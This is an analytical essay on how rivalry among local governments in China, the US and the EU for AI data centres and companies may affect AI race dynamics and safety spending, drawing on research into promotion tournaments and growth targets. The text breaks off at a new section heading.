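# How competition between local governments affects the AI race and investment in safety

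## What local governments control in AI development

Local governments in many parts of the world compete to host artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the data centres that house their computers. Data centres bring construction work and tax revenue, and AI companies bring well-paid jobs. To attract them, governments offer cheap land, tax relief and other help, and sometimes lighter rules. Chinese provinces and cities, US states and European Union (EU) member states all compete in this way.

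Competition between local governments could have effects far beyond their own areas. It might speed up AI development, or lead companies and regulators to take less care over its dangers. The size of these effects depends on what local governments control, and much of AI development is outside their control.

### Chinese provinces, cities and counties

Mainland China has 31 provincial-level units. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives an average of 10 to 11 prefecture-level cities per province and 8 to 9 counties per city. A prefecture-level city is a large territory, with farmland and small towns around an urban core. The number per province varies widely. Guangdong has 21 and Hainan has four, while Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing have none because they govern their districts and counties directly. Townships are the level below counties. *China Yearbook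 2025* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists 333 prefecture-level units, 2,846 county-level units and 38,712 township-level units at the end of 2024.

Even very small places take part in AI development. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reported that authorities in Guangdong plan a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town.

Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, called China's system "regionally decentralized authoritarian" because the central government controls appointments while lower governments run most of the economy and have influence over land, firms, finance and energy. Each level of government appoints the leaders of the level below, whereas voters choose governors in a federation. The higher level considers these leaders' economic results when deciding whom to promote.

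Public finances follow a similar pattern. By Xinhua's figures, local governments made 85.7% of general budget spending in 2024 but took in only 54.3% of the revenue. They spent roughly 24.4 trillion yuan and collected 11.9 trillion, and transfers from Beijing fill most of the gap. Cities have no discretionary power to raise taxes, according to a profile by UCLG, a worldwide association of local governments, that uses data from about 2013. Land sales were then the main source of income for prefecture-level cities, but they have since fallen. RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* reports that tighter local budgets have left less room for discretionary subsidies since about 2021 or 2022. The official recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan would also raise Beijing's share of spending, according to Yicai Global's *China to Lift Share of Central Gov't Spending in New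 Five-Year Plan*.

Local governments nevertheless write most of China's industrial policy. Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu used language models to sort some three million government documents from 2000 to 2022, and identified about 768,000 that set industrial policy. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary of their work by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, attributes 13% of these documents to the central government, 45% to provinces and 39% to cities. Subsidies appear in 48% of the cities' policies and 25% of the central government's, which rely more on regulation and market access. These figures count a national plan and a single city's notice equally, so they don't measure how much influence each level of government has. The same research found that cities have followed the priorities of higher levels more closely since 2013.

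Beijing makes several decisions that directly affect AI, including where to place national computing hubs and which chips state-funded data centres can use. The eight hubs remain the main centres of data-centre construction, according to *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026). Telecom operators, the largest of which belong to the central government, accounted for more than half of the large data-centre tenders that Wu describes for the first seven months of 2026. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) carried a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. According to the same report, regulators ordered sites less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. By June 2026, Beijing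 was also drafting a five-year plan, worth about $295 billion, for a national data-centre network with 80% domestic technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

Beijing also limits the incentives that local governments can offer. Under rules that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in June 2024, a local government may not give selected companies tax breaks or subsidies without a basis in law or the council's approval, CGTN (2024) reported. The rules include exemptions, which Huld, in *China Issues New Fair Competition Review Regulations*, thought could be used to justify discriminatory measures. In the first half of 2026, regulators reviewed more than 30,000 draft local measures and had governments change more than 6,600 of them, by the official count in HKCNA's *中國修改調整政策措施以遏制地方保護市場分割* (2026). How many of those concerned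 AI is unknown. In August 2026, the finance ministry announced a national list of forbidden local subsidies, according to Yicai's *财政部：今年将建立全国统一地方财政补贴负面清单管理机制* (2026).

Central and local governments often have the same aims, which makes it harder to measure the effect of local competition. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy in which both levels of government pushed for rapid development, with heavy investment and minimal regulation. If AI development sped up in those years, some of the increase was due to central policy and would have happened without rivalry between cities.

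### US states and EU member states

The 50 US states have far more independence. Each has an elected governor and legislature, its own taxes and its own courts. State regulators set retail electricity prices in most of the country, and counties and cities usually decide what companies may build and where. The federal government controls foreign trade, immigration and the transmission of electricity between states. Congress can also override state laws, including those on AI, wherever the Constitution gives it authority over the subject. But no federal agency vets the subsidies that states give to companies, and the federal government cannot dismiss a governor over them. Voters can remove a governor, which may partly explain why local opposition carries weight. Chen contrasts US residents who fight data centres near their homes with Chinese officials who scramble to get them.

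EU member states are sovereign countries, not local governments. They set their own income and corporate taxes, choose their own energy sources, and can leave the union, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The comparison with provinces and states makes sense because all 27 compete inside a single market. A company can build in Spain or Finland and sell in every member state without tariffs, so governments bid for the same investment. They bid under common rules, the most important of which covers state aid, meaning selective support by a member state that may distort competition. A government generally needs approval from the European Commission, the EU's executive, before it gives such support. The Commission also enforces the EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models.

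### What each can offer an AI company

Li and colleagues list three ways in which Chinese officials steer investment. They can invest directly through companies that the local government owns, work through state-owned enterprises, or attract private firms with subsidies and cheap land. For AI, they have added newer tools such as compute vouchers, which pay part of a firm's bill for renting computing power, intelligent computing centres, which are data centres built mainly to train and run AI models, and guidance funds, which put state money into companies in favoured industries. Guidance funds now supply much of the state capital that goes into AI, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The city of Zhuhai also offers recent graduates a year of free housing, then 70% off the rent in the second year and a 50% subsidy in the third, and plans 36,000 homes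 for the scheme, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*.

| | Chinese provinces and cities | US states | EU member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Cheap leases on state-owned land | Public sites; counties and cities control zoning | Sites and faster permits |
| Power | Influence over local energy firms | Retail prices, approval of many power plants | National energy policy and taxes on electricity |
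| Tax relief | Narrow, under national rules | Broad: sales, property and company taxes | Broad, within state aid rules |
| Computing power | Intelligent computing centres, compute vouchers | Mostly through public universities | Public supercomputers; a share of the cost of AI gigafactories, very large sites that the EU also funds |
| Equity | Guidance funds and other state investors | Rare | National investment banks and funds |
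| Lighter rules | Mainly looser enforcement and local pilot schemes | State law on AI, land and the environment | Planning law; national enforcement of some EU law |
| Outside their control | Chip trade, national registration of AI models | Chip exports, federal law | US chip exports, EU duties on general-purpose models |

EU member states issue export licences themselves under a common regulation, and the Netherlands has used this power to restrict sales of chip-making machines. But US companies design most of the advanced AI chips that European data centres use, and the US government decides who may buy them.

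None of these governments decides what data a developer trains its models on, how much computing power it uses, or how long it tests a model before release. Laws can attach duties to those choices, and investors can press their views on managers. ChinaTalk argues that the terms of state funding now have a disproportionate influence on what Chinese AI companies build. That influence affects a company's direction, but its engineers and executives still make the daily decisions that safety depends on.

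### Frontier AI, race dynamics and safety investment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can leave the frontier without changing, because better ones appear. The distinction matters here because the most serious worries about AI, such as that it could help someone build a weapon or act against its operators' wishes, mostly concern the strongest models. A hospital's scheduling software is also AI, but a city that subsidises it does not affect the frontier.

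Race dynamics are the ways in which rivals' fear of falling behind changes how fast and how carefully they develop AI. For example, two developers with similar models might each want another two months for testing, but both release early because each expects the other to release first and take the customers. This can happen even if neither is reckless. Developers compete over models, while local governments compete for investment, so a fierce contest between two cities for a data centre isn't necessarily connected to how hard two developers race.

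Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that developers or governments spend on preventing harm from AI. Developers use these resources for research on making models behave as intended, tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft, and monitoring after release. Governments use them for oversight through inspectors, public testing institutes, technical standards and investigations of incidents. The two kinds of investment can move in opposite directions. For example, a city might spend its budget on attracting a developer and have less left for supervising it, while the developer, now richer, hires more safety researchers. Time is the hardest resource to observe, because a developer that shortens its testing by a month may report the same safety budget as before.

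### How local competition could weaken safety

Subsidies could weaken safety by speeding up development. If a city pays part of a developer's computing bill, the developer could train its next model sooner and rivals could hurry to keep up, leaving all of them less time for testing. This would happen only if the money reached a developer near the frontier and bought computing power that the developer would otherwise have gone without. Compute vouchers seem unlikely to do this. The Foreign Policy Research Institute judged them large enough for small specialised models or a start-up's running costs, but far too small for training large general-purpose models. Large computing sites and equity stakes are more likely to speed up frontier development. Even then, developers might not test less, since a smaller computing bill leaves a developer more money to spend on safety if it chooses.

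Governments could also weaken safety directly by loosening rules or their enforcement to attract companies. When each does so because it fears losing investment to the others, the result is a race to the bottom. Xu warned of such races in China well before the current AI boom. Xu argued that officials with many tasks neglect some of them, and that competition can push standards down on others, which Xu considered much worse than neglect. A government can lower standards without a legislative vote by leaving a strict rule in place and sending fewer inspectors, which outsiders will struggle to notice.

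Which rules a government loosens matters a great deal, because data centre owners care about zoning, electricity, water and noise, while developers care about duties that apply to their models. According to an essay in American Affairs, the United States has many barriers to physical construction but hesitates to regulate algorithms and models, and China does almost the reverse. A US county that waives a zoning hearing therefore doesn't relax any safeguard on AI models, though it may help the next model arrive sooner.

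A company's threat to leave is also more credible against some rules than others. If a law covers every developer that sells in a state, a company can't avoid it by moving its head office to a neighboring state. A rule that applies only to companies based in the state is much easier to escape. Legislators may still give in to an empty threat if they can't tell that it is empty.

### When an incentive only moves a data centre

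Relocation is investment that an incentive moves from one place to another without raising the total. Suppose a state credits its tax break with $10 billion of new data centres. Perhaps $4 billion of that would have come anyway because the state has cheap power, and another $5 billion would have gone to a neighbouring state. Only the remaining $1 billion adds to total investment and computing power. The state will report $10 billion however that figure breaks down, so announcements by governments that win projects are weak evidence of the pace of AI development.

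Chen reports that Jiashan, a county on the border with Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan data centre, and that some major Chinese cities are losing new investment to towns and counties. Jiashan's efforts gained the country no computing power if the data centre would otherwise have been built in Shanghai, but they may have made the project possible if Shanghai had no land or electricity to spare. Telling which happened requires evidence of what the investor would have done without the county's offer.

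A government that grants permits in six months instead of two years lets developers use new computing power sooner, which can matter in a race even if the total amount of computing power stays the same. Relocation can also affect safety without speeding up development, if a developer moves to a place with weaker oversight and its old location's rules no longer apply to it.

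## How Chinese officials compete for promotion, and what growth targets add

When a Chinese county wins a data centre that its neighbour also wanted, the country may gain no computing power, but the county's leaders can still benefit. A large investment makes their county's economy look stronger than the neighbour's to the superiors who decide promotions. Economists call this a promotion tournament, in which officials of the same rank compete and those whose areas do best relative to the others move up.

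Promotion tournaments are the best-known explanation of why Chinese local governments pursue investment so hard. If the explanation is right, an official may have reason to subsidise an AI project that will never pay for itself, because the promotion could come years before the losses. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, and it is strongest for county leaders.

### Why superiors might rank officials

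Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen set out the theory of tournaments in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They asked why companies often give a large prize, such as a promotion, to whoever does best instead of paying each worker for what they produce. Part of the answer is that an employer can't easily tell effort from luck, and ranking workers cancels out any luck they share. If a fall in exports takes two percentage points off growth in every city of a province, the cities' order stays the same, so the province's leaders can still see who did well.

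In Lazear and Rosen's model, a worker keeps adding effort until the burden of a little more equals the expected gain in pay, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's. A wider gap therefore leads to more effort. Luck that affects only one worker reduces effort, because effort then has less influence on who wins.

Chinese local government has some of the features of such a tournament. Each province, city and county has two leaders, a party secretary and a lower-ranking head of government. A city's leaders can compare themselves with those of ten or so other cities under the same superiors. *China's Local Political Turnover in the Twenty-First Century* (Luo and Qin, 2021) found that 98% of city party secretaries and 92% of mayors went on to serve in the same province. Their main rivals are therefore the leaders of nearby cities.

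### How the number of rivals affects effort

A simple contest that the economist Gordon Tullock devised, originally to study how much people spend on seeking favours from government, shows what happens when more officials compete. Official i exerts effort eᵢ and wins with probability

pᵢ = eᵢʳ / (e₁ʳ + e₂ʳ + … + eₙʳ)

Here n is the number of officials, and r measures how sensitive the result is to effort. If r is 0, every official has the same chance of winning, regardless of effort. If r is 1, an official who exerts twice as much effort as a single rival wins two times out of three. As r rises further, the hardest worker becomes more likely to win.

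Suppose that promotion is worth V to each official and that effort costs its own amount, so 10 units of effort cost 10. An official's expected gain is then pᵢV − eᵢ. When all n officials exert the same effort e, one more unit from one of them raises that official's chance of winning by about r(n−1)/(n²e). The official stops adding effort when this extra chance, multiplied by V, is worth no more than the 1 that the unit costs. That gives

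e = rV(n−1)/n²

Adding rivals reduces each official's effort but raises the total. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, two rivals exert 25 each, or 50 in total, while ten exert 9 each, or 90 in total. Taking part also becomes less attractive. With two rivals, each exerts 25 for an even chance of the prize, worth 50, so the expected net gain is 25. With ten, each exerts 9 for a chance worth 10, and the expected net gain falls to 1.

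For a local leader, effort mostly means investment decisions, such as Li and colleagues' examples of building infrastructure and stimulating the economy. The formula assumes that officials bear the burden of their own effort. But mayors who give developers cheap land spend the city's resources rather than their own, so they may go well beyond the level the formula implies. The losers' projects also remain after the contest ends, which is one way that promotion tournaments could lead to duplicate investment.

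### Whether growth wins promotion

The theory only works if superiors promote officials whose economies grow faster. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, provided the most influential evidence that they do. Li and Zhou followed the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995 and recorded whether each was promoted, moved to a post at the same level or lost office. Leaders of faster-growing provinces were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose office. Average growth over a leader's whole time in office mattered more than growth in a single year, as one would expect if superiors know that a good year can be luck.

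Li and Zhou's paper had nearly 3,000 English-language citations and almost 5,900 Chinese ones by January 2022, according to Pang, Keng and Zhang's *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (2023). But later tests often failed to find the same pattern. Of ten tests that Pang and colleagues list, including Li and Zhou's own, three found that economic performance significantly improved a leader's promotion prospects, five found no significant effect, and two found an effect for county leaders but not for city or provincial leaders.

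Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers define a promotion. A city leader who moves to an ordinary post in the provincial people's congress keeps the same formal rank but loses most of their authority. Luo and Qin classify this as the end of a career, while a researcher who looked only at rank would call it a move at the same level. There are only 31 provinces, so a few such choices can change the result. According to Luo and Qin, the political scientist Fubing Su and co-authors found that Li and Zhou's results could reverse once they corrected coding errors in key variables.

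Studies of more senior officials have also gone against the original finding. Shih, Adolph and Liu's *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012) examined how members of the Central Committee, the body from which the party's top leadership comes, ranked within the party from 1982 to 2002. It found no significant reward for economic growth. Su later returned to provincial leaders with Ran Tao in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024), which covered 1978 to 2020, a much longer period than Li and Zhou had studied. It found that growth did not improve a leader's chances of promotion, whereas having worked with central leaders did.

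Growth and connections may matter most together. In *Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014) examined provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. They counted a leader as connected if that person had once worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven to nine people who run the party. A one-standard-deviation increase in growth raised the probability of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for others, a large difference given that the average probability was 7%. Leaders with weak growth rarely won promotion, whether or not they had connections.

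Jia and colleagues suggest that top politicians want capable subordinates but fear that capable people will replace them. A former colleague is more likely to be loyal, so promoting one is safer. In line with this, the pattern was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than the connected politician and therefore less of a rival. These are still correlations, and connected leaders might have received help from Beijing that raised their provinces' growth. However, Jia and colleagues found no sign that connections brought more fiscal transfers, state bank loans or special economic zones.

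If they are right, researchers who average over all provincial leaders could easily miss a real effect on some of them. Su and Tao's findings are harder to reconcile with a general contest in which the best economic performer wins.

### Cities, counties and the speed of promotion

City leaders are more relevant to AI than provincial leaders, because cities negotiate many of the deals with companies. Luo and Qin found that city leaders from 2000 to 2018 were more likely to be promoted if their own city grew faster, and less likely if neighbouring cities did. The second result is especially useful evidence of a tournament, in which a rival's success lowers a leader's chances. The link between growth and promotion was firmer for party secretaries than for mayors.

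In *Replicating the literature on prefecture-level meritocratic promotion in China*, Wiebe (2024) reanalysed three papers, including Li and colleagues' study of growth targets, and found that the evidence of meritocratic promotion among city leaders did not hold up under reasonable changes in method. Wiebe did not test Luo and Qin's paper, so the reanalysis doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to be cautious about city-level results, since findings that depend on how a researcher sets up the test deserve less confidence.

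The evidence for county leaders is better. Pang and colleagues list two tests that include counties, and both found a significant effect at that level in data from 1999 to 2007. Pang and colleagues note that performance generally counts for more among junior leaders, who have not yet shown what they can do. By the time a leader runs a province, superiors have other information to judge them by.

*Time Is Power* (Zeng and Wong, 2020) measured how long four types of local leader waited for promotion, instead of whether a particular post led to one. It found that good economic performance shortened the wait, but generally by too little to overcome the age ceiling, above which further promotion becomes very unlikely. A county leader may therefore be promoted a year or two sooner because of growth and still retire at much the same rank.

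Pang and colleagues argue that all of this research tests the wrong link. Even if growth helps an official win promotion, the official may decide that cultivating superiors, professing loyalty or paying bribes is a better use of time and money. They therefore tested whether competition for promotion changed what leaders did, using data from prefecture-level cities from 2000 to 2015. They measured effort by government spending and by the borrowing of local financing companies. Neither the number of posts available nor a leader's own advantages in the competition had a significant effect on effort.

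Their result is a serious problem for the theory, because the Tullock contest implies that officials respond to their odds of promotion. But it doesn't rule out an incentive that affects all officials equally. If all city leaders spend heavily because they believe growth helps them get promoted, small differences in their odds might not change spending much. Budgets are also a rough measure of effort, since a mayor can court investors without spending more.

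The kind of performance matters too. *The Limits of Career Concerns in Federalism* (Persson and Zhuravskaya, 2015), a study of provincial party secretaries from 1980 to 2005, found that superiors rewarded investment in infrastructure and construction, but not spending on education or health care. Secretaries who had risen through the ranks in the province they governed spent relatively more on schools and health and less on infrastructure, and were less likely to be promoted. A data centre is more like a road than a school in this respect, because it is large, visible and quick to appear in investment figures.

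Growth therefore seems to have helped county leaders win promotion, at least until 2007, and to have helped provincial leaders mainly when they had the right connections. Whether it helped city leaders is still unclear. None of these tests measured competition for AI investment, and local governments have other reasons to want it, including tax revenue and the wish to carry out Beijing's priorities. So strong competition between cities over AI is consistent with a promotion tournament but doesn't prove that one is causing it.

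### How a target changes the contest

A growth target is the rate of economic growth that a government announces for its area for a year or a five-year plan. Since market reforms began, these targets have not bound officials as they did under central planning. Governments still spend months discussing them, and lower levels usually set higher targets than the levels above. Li and colleagues try to explain both facts by modelling a contest in which officials learn from targets how much growth matters to their superiors. Their figures below come from the 2017 version of the study, and the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2019 has the same central prediction.

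In the model, the central leader first chooses a target for the provinces and how much effort to make. Provincial leaders see both, then choose their own effort and a target for their cities. City leaders choose their effort last. A city's growth depends on the effort of all three levels multiplied together, so hard work at one level makes work at the others more productive. An official's chance of promotion is their score divided by the sum of all the competitors' scores.

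Li and colleagues assume that a higher growth target makes a leader's score, and therefore promotion, more sensitive to growth. In their simplest example, the score is a constant plus growth minus the target. Suppose the constant is 5 and two cities grow by 10% and 9%. With a target of 8%, they score 7 and 6, so the leader of the faster city has a 54% chance of promotion. With a target of 12%, they score 3 and 2, and that leader's chance rises to 60%. Because the same lead of one percentage point now improves the chance of promotion more, both leaders have more reason to pursue growth.

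Superiors can raise the target only so far before officials may stop trying. If promotion depends too heavily on growth, competing takes more effort than a chance of promotion is worth. In the model, each official then makes a large effort with some probability and none otherwise, and average effort falls. The best target for a superior is the highest one at which every official still finds it worthwhile to compete.

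The Tullock contest gives a simplified version of this limit, with r standing in for the effect of the target. Each official's chance of promotion is worth V/n and costs rV(n−1)/n² in effort. The official gains from taking part only if

r ≤ n/(n−1)

The limit on r is about 1.03 for China's 31 provinces and about 1.11 for the ten cities of a typical province. With a prize of 100 and r at the cities' limit, each city leader exerts effort of 10 for a one-in-ten chance of winning, and just breaks even. If r were 1.2, effort would rise to 10.8, more than the expected prize of 10, and staying out would be better. Officials with fewer rivals can therefore tolerate a contest that is more sensitive to growth, so a province can set its cities a higher target than Beijing sets the provinces.

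Li and colleagues' model differs from the simple contest in two ways. First, the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, so each additional unit adds more burden than the one before, and the limit becomes 2n/(n−1), or about 2.07 for 31 provinces and 2.22 for ten cities. Second, sensitivity varies with growth and the target instead of being a fixed r. In both versions, if superiors at every level use the same promotion rule, targets rise from one level to the next exactly when the number of rivals falls. In China, the number of rivals falls, on average, at each step down.

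### How much each level adds

Target amplification means that each lower level of government sets a higher growth target than the level above it. The table shows Li and colleagues' data for five-year plans. The plan that began in 1991 appears twice because Beijing and the provinces revised it partway through.

| Period | Central target (% a year) | Average provincial target (% a year) | Provincial average above central target by | Share of provinces above central target |
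|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 7.5 | 8.15 | 9% | 69% |
| 1991–1992 | 6.0 | 6.83 | 14% | 50% |
| 1993–1995 | 8.5 | 10.37 | 22% | 83% |
| 1996–2000 | 8.0 | 10.45 | 31% | 94% |
| 2001–2005 | 7.0 | 8.98 | 28% | 100% |
| 2006–2010 | 7.5 | 10.15 | 35% | 100% |
| 2011–2015 | 7.0 | 10.70 | 53% | 100% |
| 2016–2020 | 6.55 | 7.68 | 17% | 84% |

Li and colleagues summarise the difference as 10% to 30%, but in their figures it is above that range for 2006–2010 and far above it for 2011–2015. Cities set higher targets than provinces did. In 2011, when Beijing was asking for 8% growth, the average target for the year was 11.0% for provinces and 13.7% for cities.

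The revision of growth targets in the early 1990s shows how strongly local governments respond when their superiors' priorities change. China's leaders had been divided over market reform, and half the provinces had set targets no higher than the central government's. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping, then the country's most powerful politician, toured the south to argue for faster reform. The next year, the central government raised its target by 2.5 percentage points, and the provinces raised theirs by an average of 3.5.

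In Li and colleagues' data, a province or city that set its annual growth target one percentage point higher grew about half a point faster, after accounting for lasting differences between places and the previous year's growth. Local officials might have inflated the growth figures to match their targets, but electricity use also rose faster in provinces with higher targets, which suggests that at least some of the growth was real. The comparison can't show how much the targets contributed to growth, since governments that expect a good year may set higher targets.

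### Whether the number of rivals explains the pattern

Li and colleagues' explanation implies that provinces with more cities should set lower targets. They tested this on five-year plans from 1991 to 2015. When they simply counted cities, each additional city was associated with a target 0.027 points lower, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

Counting every city in a province may be misleading, because leaders of small, poor cities have little hope of promotion and may hardly compete. Li and colleagues therefore also did a count limited to the largest cities that together produce 70% of a province's output, about six on average. Each additional large city was associated with a growth target 0.127 percentage points lower. At that rate, going from six large cities to twelve would reduce an average provincial target from 9.24% to 8.48%.

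Fast growth might also lead a province to create more cities, which would hide part of the effect. Li and colleagues therefore used each province's number of cities in 1956 to predict its number today. This raised the estimated effect to 0.095 points per city, or 0.179 per large city. All these results are in the direction the model predicts.

They explain the full pattern less convincingly. The number of rivals falls by about 21 between the national contest and a provincial one. At 0.095 points per city, that would raise the target by about 2 points, roughly the gap between central and provincial targets in several of the plans. But a city has only about two fewer counties than a province has cities, which would add 0.2 points, while city targets were more than 2 points above provincial ones in every year from 2004 to 2012.

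The model's simplest score implies even smaller differences. With growth of 10%, the number of rivals would raise provincial targets only about a third of a percentage point above the central one (half the growth rate, multiplied by the difference between 1/10 and 1/31). Other versions of the score could produce larger gaps, but something besides the number of rivals probably matters, especially in the step from provinces to cities.

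Lower levels of government may set higher targets because the promotion rule differs between levels. Li and colleagues note that provincial targets could exceed the central one even with equal numbers of rivals, if Beijing's rule responds more to growth than the provinces' rule does. Beijing could then draw out full effort with a lower target. Caution could also explain the higher targets. A province that has promised Beijing 8% may ask its cities for 10%, so that it still reaches 8% if some of them fall short. If every level adds such a margin, targets will rise at each level down, regardless of the number of rivals.

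Li and colleagues tested two other explanations and found little support for either. One is that local governments set high targets to attract money from higher levels of government, but those with higher targets did not receive larger transfers. The other is that officials set high targets to show loyalty, which should help their careers. But among city leaders from 2003 to 2014, an official's own target had no significant effect on promotion.

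The same data supported the assumption that a higher target makes promotion more sensitive to growth, although the link between growth and promotion was significant only after Li and colleagues controlled for officials' age, education, post and time in office. Wiebe's reanalysis puts this result, among others, in doubt.

For AI, the fact that lower levels of government amplify targets matters more than exactly why they do it. If Beijing asks for more computing power or more AI companies and each level adds to the request, cities and counties could plan far more than Beijing wanted. Growth targets are only an analogy, because AI plans often lack a single number that each level can raise, and the central government can block projects through its control of chips and national hubs.

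### What superiors assess now

Beijing has reduced the formal importance of growth since 2013. In December of that year, the party's organisation department, which manages officials' careers, told local authorities not to choose leaders simply by the size or growth of their economies. According to Luo and Qin, it also called for closer attention to government debt and stopped assessing gross domestic product (GDP) in areas where the state restricts development. In May 2014 Xi Jinping described slower growth as China's "New Normal".

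Targets soon reflected the change. In 2015, 13% of provinces set annual targets below the national one. None had done so in any year since 1997. The average gap between provincial and city targets shrank from 2.7 percentage points in 2011 to 0.5 in 2015. A change in superiors' priorities is a much more plausible reason than the number of provinces and cities, which hardly changed in those years.

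Provinces have similarly changed how they score counties. According to Zhang (2023), in *Contest in Multitasking*, provinces first ranked counties mainly by GDP, then began to divide them into groups with similar conditions, and from 2018 introduced broader assessments of "high-quality development". By 2021, about 60% of the 24 provinces Zhang surveyed had introduced these broader assessments. In Anhui, for example, the 2003 ranking of 61 counties relied mainly on total and per-person GDP. The 2018 version compared counties within four groups, gave more weight to the environment, and had separate categories for strong manufacturing counties and strong ecological ones.

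Zhang argues that officials can put more effort into growth when other tasks also count towards promotion. When growth is the only task, officials in a county with poor prospects may give up, and those in the leading counties can relax. If the officials who gave up can compete on the environment instead, they have a reason to try again, and Zhang's model predicts more effort on both tasks as officials specialise in what they do relatively well. Officials in some counties might then stop pursuing data centres that don't suit them, while those in counties with cheap power and land compete harder.

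Officials still can't work out their chances of promotion from a score. According to Su and Tao, assessors consider five aspects of an official. Work achievements are one of these, and economic growth is only part of work achievements. The final rating depends on the opinions of colleagues, subordinates and superiors. The party also assesses and promotes officials through separate procedures with different regulations, so a good rating doesn't entitle anyone to a better post. Standards vary from place to place.

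Su and Tao also note that this system began to take shape in practice only in the second half of the 1990s, after the period that Li and Zhou studied. Formal scoring therefore can't explain any career advantage that leaders of faster-growing provinces had before 1995.

Growth targets have continued to fall. Beijing lowered the national target from around 5% in 2025 to a range of 4.5% to 5% for 2026. Most provinces set targets between 5% and 6% in 2025, so they still tended to aim above the national target, but by much less than in the 2000s.

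In 2026 the Communist Party also ran a campaign for a "correct view of political achievements" (正确政绩观). The party uses this long-standing phrase to urge officials to pursue lasting results and avoid vanity projects, false statistics and reckless borrowing. A mayor who takes the campaign seriously might hesitate to build a computing centre that has no customers. But superiors still control appointments, and AI is a national priority, so another mayor could present the same centre as a model of high-quality development. Officials may keep competing, but on computing capacity instead of GDP.

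Broader assessments also depend on whether superiors can check what officials report. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang studied this problem using mayors' enforcement of the One Child Policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of performance that they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The researchers concluded that the government meant to reward merit but underestimated how hard the reports were to verify. Superiors who also assessed mayors on AI safety could face the same difficulty, because it is much easier to verify that a data centre was built than that an accident was prevented.

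## Why local governments invest in the same industries

A promotion tournament gives officials a reason to chase investment, but it doesn't explain why so many of them choose the same industries. In 2004, Li-An Zhou, who wrote the 2005 study of provincial promotions with Hongbin Li, traced two persistent problems in China to the way superiors rank officials. One was duplicative investment, in which many areas invest in the same industry beyond what total demand or local advantages justify. The other was local protectionism, in which governments shield their own companies from competitors elsewhere in the country.

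### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

Zhou's later review, *晋升锦标赛*, restates the argument that officials whose superiors judge them by relative performance have reason to improve their own economy and, where they can, to hold back a rival's. Only one official can get a given post, so rivals for it may refuse to cooperate even when both their cities would benefit. In *中国地方官员的晋升锦标赛模式研究* (2007), Zhou added that such officials compete for political gain with little regard for the economic cost.

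Suppose two cities can each back either AI or a local speciality, such as ceramics. The figures below are invented.

| | City B chooses AI | City B chooses its speciality |
|---|---|---|
| City A chooses AI | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 10, B earns 5 |
| City A chooses its speciality | A earns 5, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If officials care only about what their own city earns, each city will want to invest in AI only if the other does not. When city B invests in AI, city A earns 5 from its speciality and 4 from AI. When B stays out, A earns 10 from AI. So one city invests in AI and the other in its speciality, and together they earn 15, the highest total available.

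Now suppose superiors promote the official whose city earns more, so officials care only about the gap in earnings. If B invests in AI, A falls 5 behind by keeping to its speciality but draws level by investing too. If B stays out of AI, A gets 5 ahead by investing. Each city therefore does better by choosing AI, whatever the other does. Both choose it and earn 8 in total, instead of the 10 they would have earned if neither had.

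Officials don't have to be so single-minded for this to happen. Suppose an official values the city's own earnings minus a fraction w of the rival's. If B is already investing in AI, investing in it too is worth 4 − 4w to A's leader, and staying out is worth 5 − 10w. A's leader prefers to invest whenever w is above 1/6, because investing lowers A's earnings by 1 and B's by 6.

Officials have less reason to spoil a rival's lead when they have more rivals. If superiors compare an official with the average of nine other cities, giving up 1 unit to take 6 from one of them lowers that average by only two-thirds of a unit, so the official ends up worse off. With five rivals, the average falls by 1.2 units, so the move is worthwhile. Spoiling a rival's lead could therefore make sense if only a province's six or so largest cities are serious contenders, but it makes much less sense if every city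 is.

Duplication on its own is weak evidence of a promotion tournament, because officials who care only about their own totals could also end up with two AI industries by accident. If both must commit money before they know the other's choice, each may choose AI in the hope that the other will not. With these figures, AI and the speciality are equally attractive to each official when the other chooses AI five times out of six. If both choose AI at that rate, they will both build AI industries 69% of the time.

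A better test is whether officials turn down business that would help a rival. *Tournament-style political competition and local protectionism* (Fang, Li and Wu, 2025) examined government purchasing and companies' equity investments across Chinese cities. According to Zhou's review, officials who faced stiffer competition for promotion bought less from companies in competing cities, and companies based in the officials' own cities, especially state-owned ones, invested less in those competing cities. This is close to what Zhou predicted.

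Officials who want promotion may either close their markets to their neighbours or integrate with them, depending on conditions, according to a model in *区域一体化、经济增长与政治晋升* (Xianxiang Xu, Li and Wang, 2007). For example, an official might welcome a neighbour's AI cluster if local suppliers would gain more from it than the neighbour would.

### Other reasons to choose the same industry

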